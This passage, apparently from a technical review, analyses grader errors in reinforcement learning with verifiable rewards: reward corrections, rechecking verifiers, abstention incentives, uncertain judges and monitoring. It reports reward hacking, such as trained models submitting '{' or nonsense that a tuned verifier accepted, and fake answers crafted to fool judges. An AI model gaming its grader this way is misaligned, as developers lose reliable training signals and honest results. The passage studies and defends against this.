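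Most of these runs left out the division by the standard deviation. In groups that contain only answers, the correction then only multiplies every advantage by 1/J (1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM). That amounts to weakening the KL penalty, so a developer might get the same gain without estimating error rates. This could explain why the corrected Llama model reached 71.0% with artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, but only 65.7% with accurate rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as a form of regularisation.

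In the runs that kept the division, correcting the reward alone should have made no difference, because the correction cancels out. But accuracy changed by −3.7, −0.3 and +0.8 points in three comparisons. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that their method also needs its second part, an estimate of what the standard deviation would be under correct grading. If the correction cancels out, though, these differences are more likely to be ordinary variation between runs. The largest difference exceeds most of the reported gains, and the full method gained between 2 and 3 points.

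Cai and colleagues call the formula above a backward correction and also propose a forward correction that needs only β. A simple version subtracts 1 − β from every verdict, so right answers average 0 and wrong ones −J. This is enough to favour right answers over wrong ones, but to keep the break-even confidence at t, an abstention would have to score −J(1 − t), which depends on α. When abstaining has a payoff, the forward correction therefore loses its main advantage of needing only β.

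During training, β is estimated by sending some of a rule checker's rejections (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi) to a small language model. With real graders, the corrections beat the rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. With artificial false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 for uncorrected training.

The forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, even though they gave it the true error rates. With such a key, the grader always accepts the model's most common wrong answer to a question and always rejects the right one. A correction based on average error rates can't reverse that, and neither can a reward of 0.575 for abstaining, because that wrong answer always receives a reward of 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking the labels was the only remedy for wrong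 reference answers.

Both teams used binary rewards and gave no reward for abstaining, so neither tested whether a correction restores the intended threshold. The formula also assumes random errors, but the lenient judges in Yue and Vance's runs rewarded particular wrong answers, which the models then memorised.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false positives and false negatives to the grading of grade-school mathematics, and the loss in accuracy persisted even with many more replies per question. For abstention, extra replies would give a more precise estimate of q, the chance of acceptance, but wouldn't bring q closer to p.

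### Rechecking rejected answers

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so one remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to do this, using 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers. Because TinyV checks only rejected answers, running it added just 6% to training time.

Two models averaged 2.6 and 2.8 points higher accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks than models trained with the rule checker alone. Much of this came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check, where the gains were 10.0 and 6.4 points. Gains on the other three averaged 0.2 and 1.6 points, but a rule checker graded those three, which may have favoured the models trained to satisfy it.

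TinyV could matter more for models that can abstain. Early in training, the rule checker rejected all eight replies to 50% of the problems, while stronger language models did so for only 35%. If a group of replies had no accepted answers but included abstentions, training would push the model towards abstaining, including on problems it had just solved.

Rechecking can also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. Huang and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the net effect for similar systems. They tested a rule checker alone and with several second verifiers on answers to Skywork-OR1, a set of hard mathematics problems. The table converts their precision and recall into error rates. It assumes that 64% of the answers were right, a figure implied by the share of right answers among those the rule checker rejected. For graders that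 were also used in training on Skywork-OR1, the last column gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Grader | α | β | p* at t = 0.5 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker alone | 1.9% | 12.3% | 0.56 | 58.7% |
| With an untuned 1.5B model | 7.6% | 9.7% | 0.51 | – |
| With the same model tuned to check answers | 7.0% | 6.7% | 0.50 | 55.5% |
| With general-verifier (1.5B) | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.49 | 60.6% |
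| With xVerify (3B) | 1.9% | 4.2% | 0.51 | – |

The untuned model recovered about a fifth of the wrongly rejected answers but made false positives four times as common. The combined grader was therefore slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with J falling from 0.86 to 0.83. The incentive still improved at t = 0.5, where p* moved from 0.56 to 0.51. At t = 0.25, p* moved from 0.27 to 0.21, so errors that had slightly favoured abstaining now favoured guessing. With xVerify, β fell by two thirds and α hardly changed, which improves the incentive at any threshold.

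### Better accuracy, worse training

A verifier that does better on a fixed sample can still train a worse model. On a second dataset, DeepScaleR, using the untuned 1.5B verifier raised the trained model's accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. With the tuned verifier, which was more accurate on the fixed sample, the trained model reached only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, it had begun to submit single characters such as "{" or long strings of nonsense, and the tuned verifier accepted them.

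Running the rule checker first doesn't protect against this, because the checker always rejects "{" and passes it to the second verifier. If abstaining had been an option, "{" would have earned more than "I don't know" at almost any threshold.

Huang and colleagues then tried to fool the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. On the six kinds compared in full in the main text, the tuned verifier accepted between 10.6% and 35.0% of the fake answers, and xVerify accepted at most 1.1%. xVerify gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for a fake answer to influence. When they trained a model with xVerify, the model's reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

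The untuned grader accepted up to 25.5% of one kind of fake answer, but no model exploited this flaw during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models they trained were too weak to find it, so a stronger model might.

Developers can also train a judge to reject known tricks. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other phrases that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Making the judge give its own answer first requires no list of tricks, but it works only if the judge can solve the problems.

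Using a trusted grader for some of the training is only a partial remedy. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with exploitable errors, using one every ten steps let models that would otherwise have stopped improving eventually catch up. Preventing collapse took a trusted grader every second step, and the model still exploited the errors.

### Judges that withhold a verdict

A judge could also decline to grade answers it is unsure about. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this with judges that had no reference answer. The method measures a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities the judge gives to the possible verdicts. If the uncertainty is below a cut-off, the judge issues a verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, reads the top three results and tries again with a second cut-off. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict.

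The developer picks a limit on the error rate, such as 10%. The method uses about 1,000 labelled answers to find the cut-offs that allow the most verdicts while keeping an upper confidence bound on the error rate below the limit. For any fixed pair of cut-offs, the bound holds with 95% confidence. Searching through many pairs weakens this guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that accounts for the search. In the main tests, average error rates stayed within the limit for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter language model that saw the reference answers, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model.

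The limit applies to all issued verdicts together, not to α and β separately. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an error rate of 10% and meets a 10% limit, even though α is 1 and every guess earns full credit. On questions where only 10% of answers are right, a judge that rejects every answer also meets the limit, and training on its verdicts would favour always abstaining.

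Strict limits also leave most answers ungraded. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-70B's answers on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge issued a verdict.

| Questions | 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 46% | 85% | 100% |
| PopQA | 0% | 4% | 31% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 7% | 31% | 53% |
| NQ-open | 0% | 5% | 23% | 51% |

The web search accounts for much of this coverage. At a 20% limit, this judge graded 51% of NQ-open answers with the search and 12% without it.

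Badshah and colleagues mark the ungraded answers for human review but did not carry out the review, so these answers drop out. In an evaluation, the remaining answers may be easier than average. In training, even a judge that never errs can give a poor incentive, depending on what the developer does with the ungraded answers. Suppose such a judge grades 80% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. If ungraded answers score the same as an abstention, the model avoids the penalty for most of its wrong answers, and at t = 0.5 the break-even confidence falls to 0.33. Removing these answers from the GRPO group gives the same result. If they count as rejected, β is 20% and the break-even confidence rises to 0.63.

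The method has not been tested as a training reward, and training would change the answers that the cut-offs were chosen for. The error rates did stay within their limits three months later, when most of the top three links in the search results were different or in a different order. But a judge can be confident even when the evidence conflicts, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out, and a cut-off based on confidence won't catch these cases.

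### Monitoring during training

Because a grader's error rates can change during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring α and β on the model's own outputs at the start and end. Huang and colleagues checked more often, at each saved version of the model, by generating replies to 1,000 training questions and comparing the grader's average reward with one based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The exploit with "{" showed up as a gap between the two averages.

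But comparing averages can miss errors that cancel. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right. Out of every 100 answers, the lenient grader rejects 4 right ones and accepts 4 wrong ones. The average reward is exactly correct, but the break-even confidence at t = 0.5 is still 0.40. A useful check has to count the two kinds of error separately.

Estimating α, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, becomes harder as a model learns to abstain, because there are fewer wrong answers to check. If the model abstains on 70% of 1,000 questions and gets 10% of the rest wrong, only 30 wrong answers remain. If the grader accepts 3 of them, α could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Blocking the words "I don't know", as Yue and Vance did to test which answers their models could still produce, would yield more wrong answers. It would also show whether the grader accepts the right answers that the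 model gives when it can't abstain.

Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the model's refusals by kind afterwards. In their tests with former-state capitals, judges that rejected at most two of the twelve correct training answers led models to refuse at most 12% of the capitals they knew. With seven or more rejections, models refused 28% to 98%. With four to six, the range was 5% to 65%, too wide for the first count to predict much, so the second count is still necessary.

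The second count needs enough questions of each kind, and an ordinary test set may have too few of some, such as those about the former-state capitals. A similar problem occurs when models train on their own majority votes. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

Developers can sometimes use such checks to decide what to repair. In Zhang's work on faulty programming tests, checking 16 sample programs per task predicted where the tests would accept wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half the false positives. If a judge rejects most right answers of one kind, a developer could similarly have people label those answers, or grade them by agreement among the model's own answers, and keep the judge for the questions it grades well.
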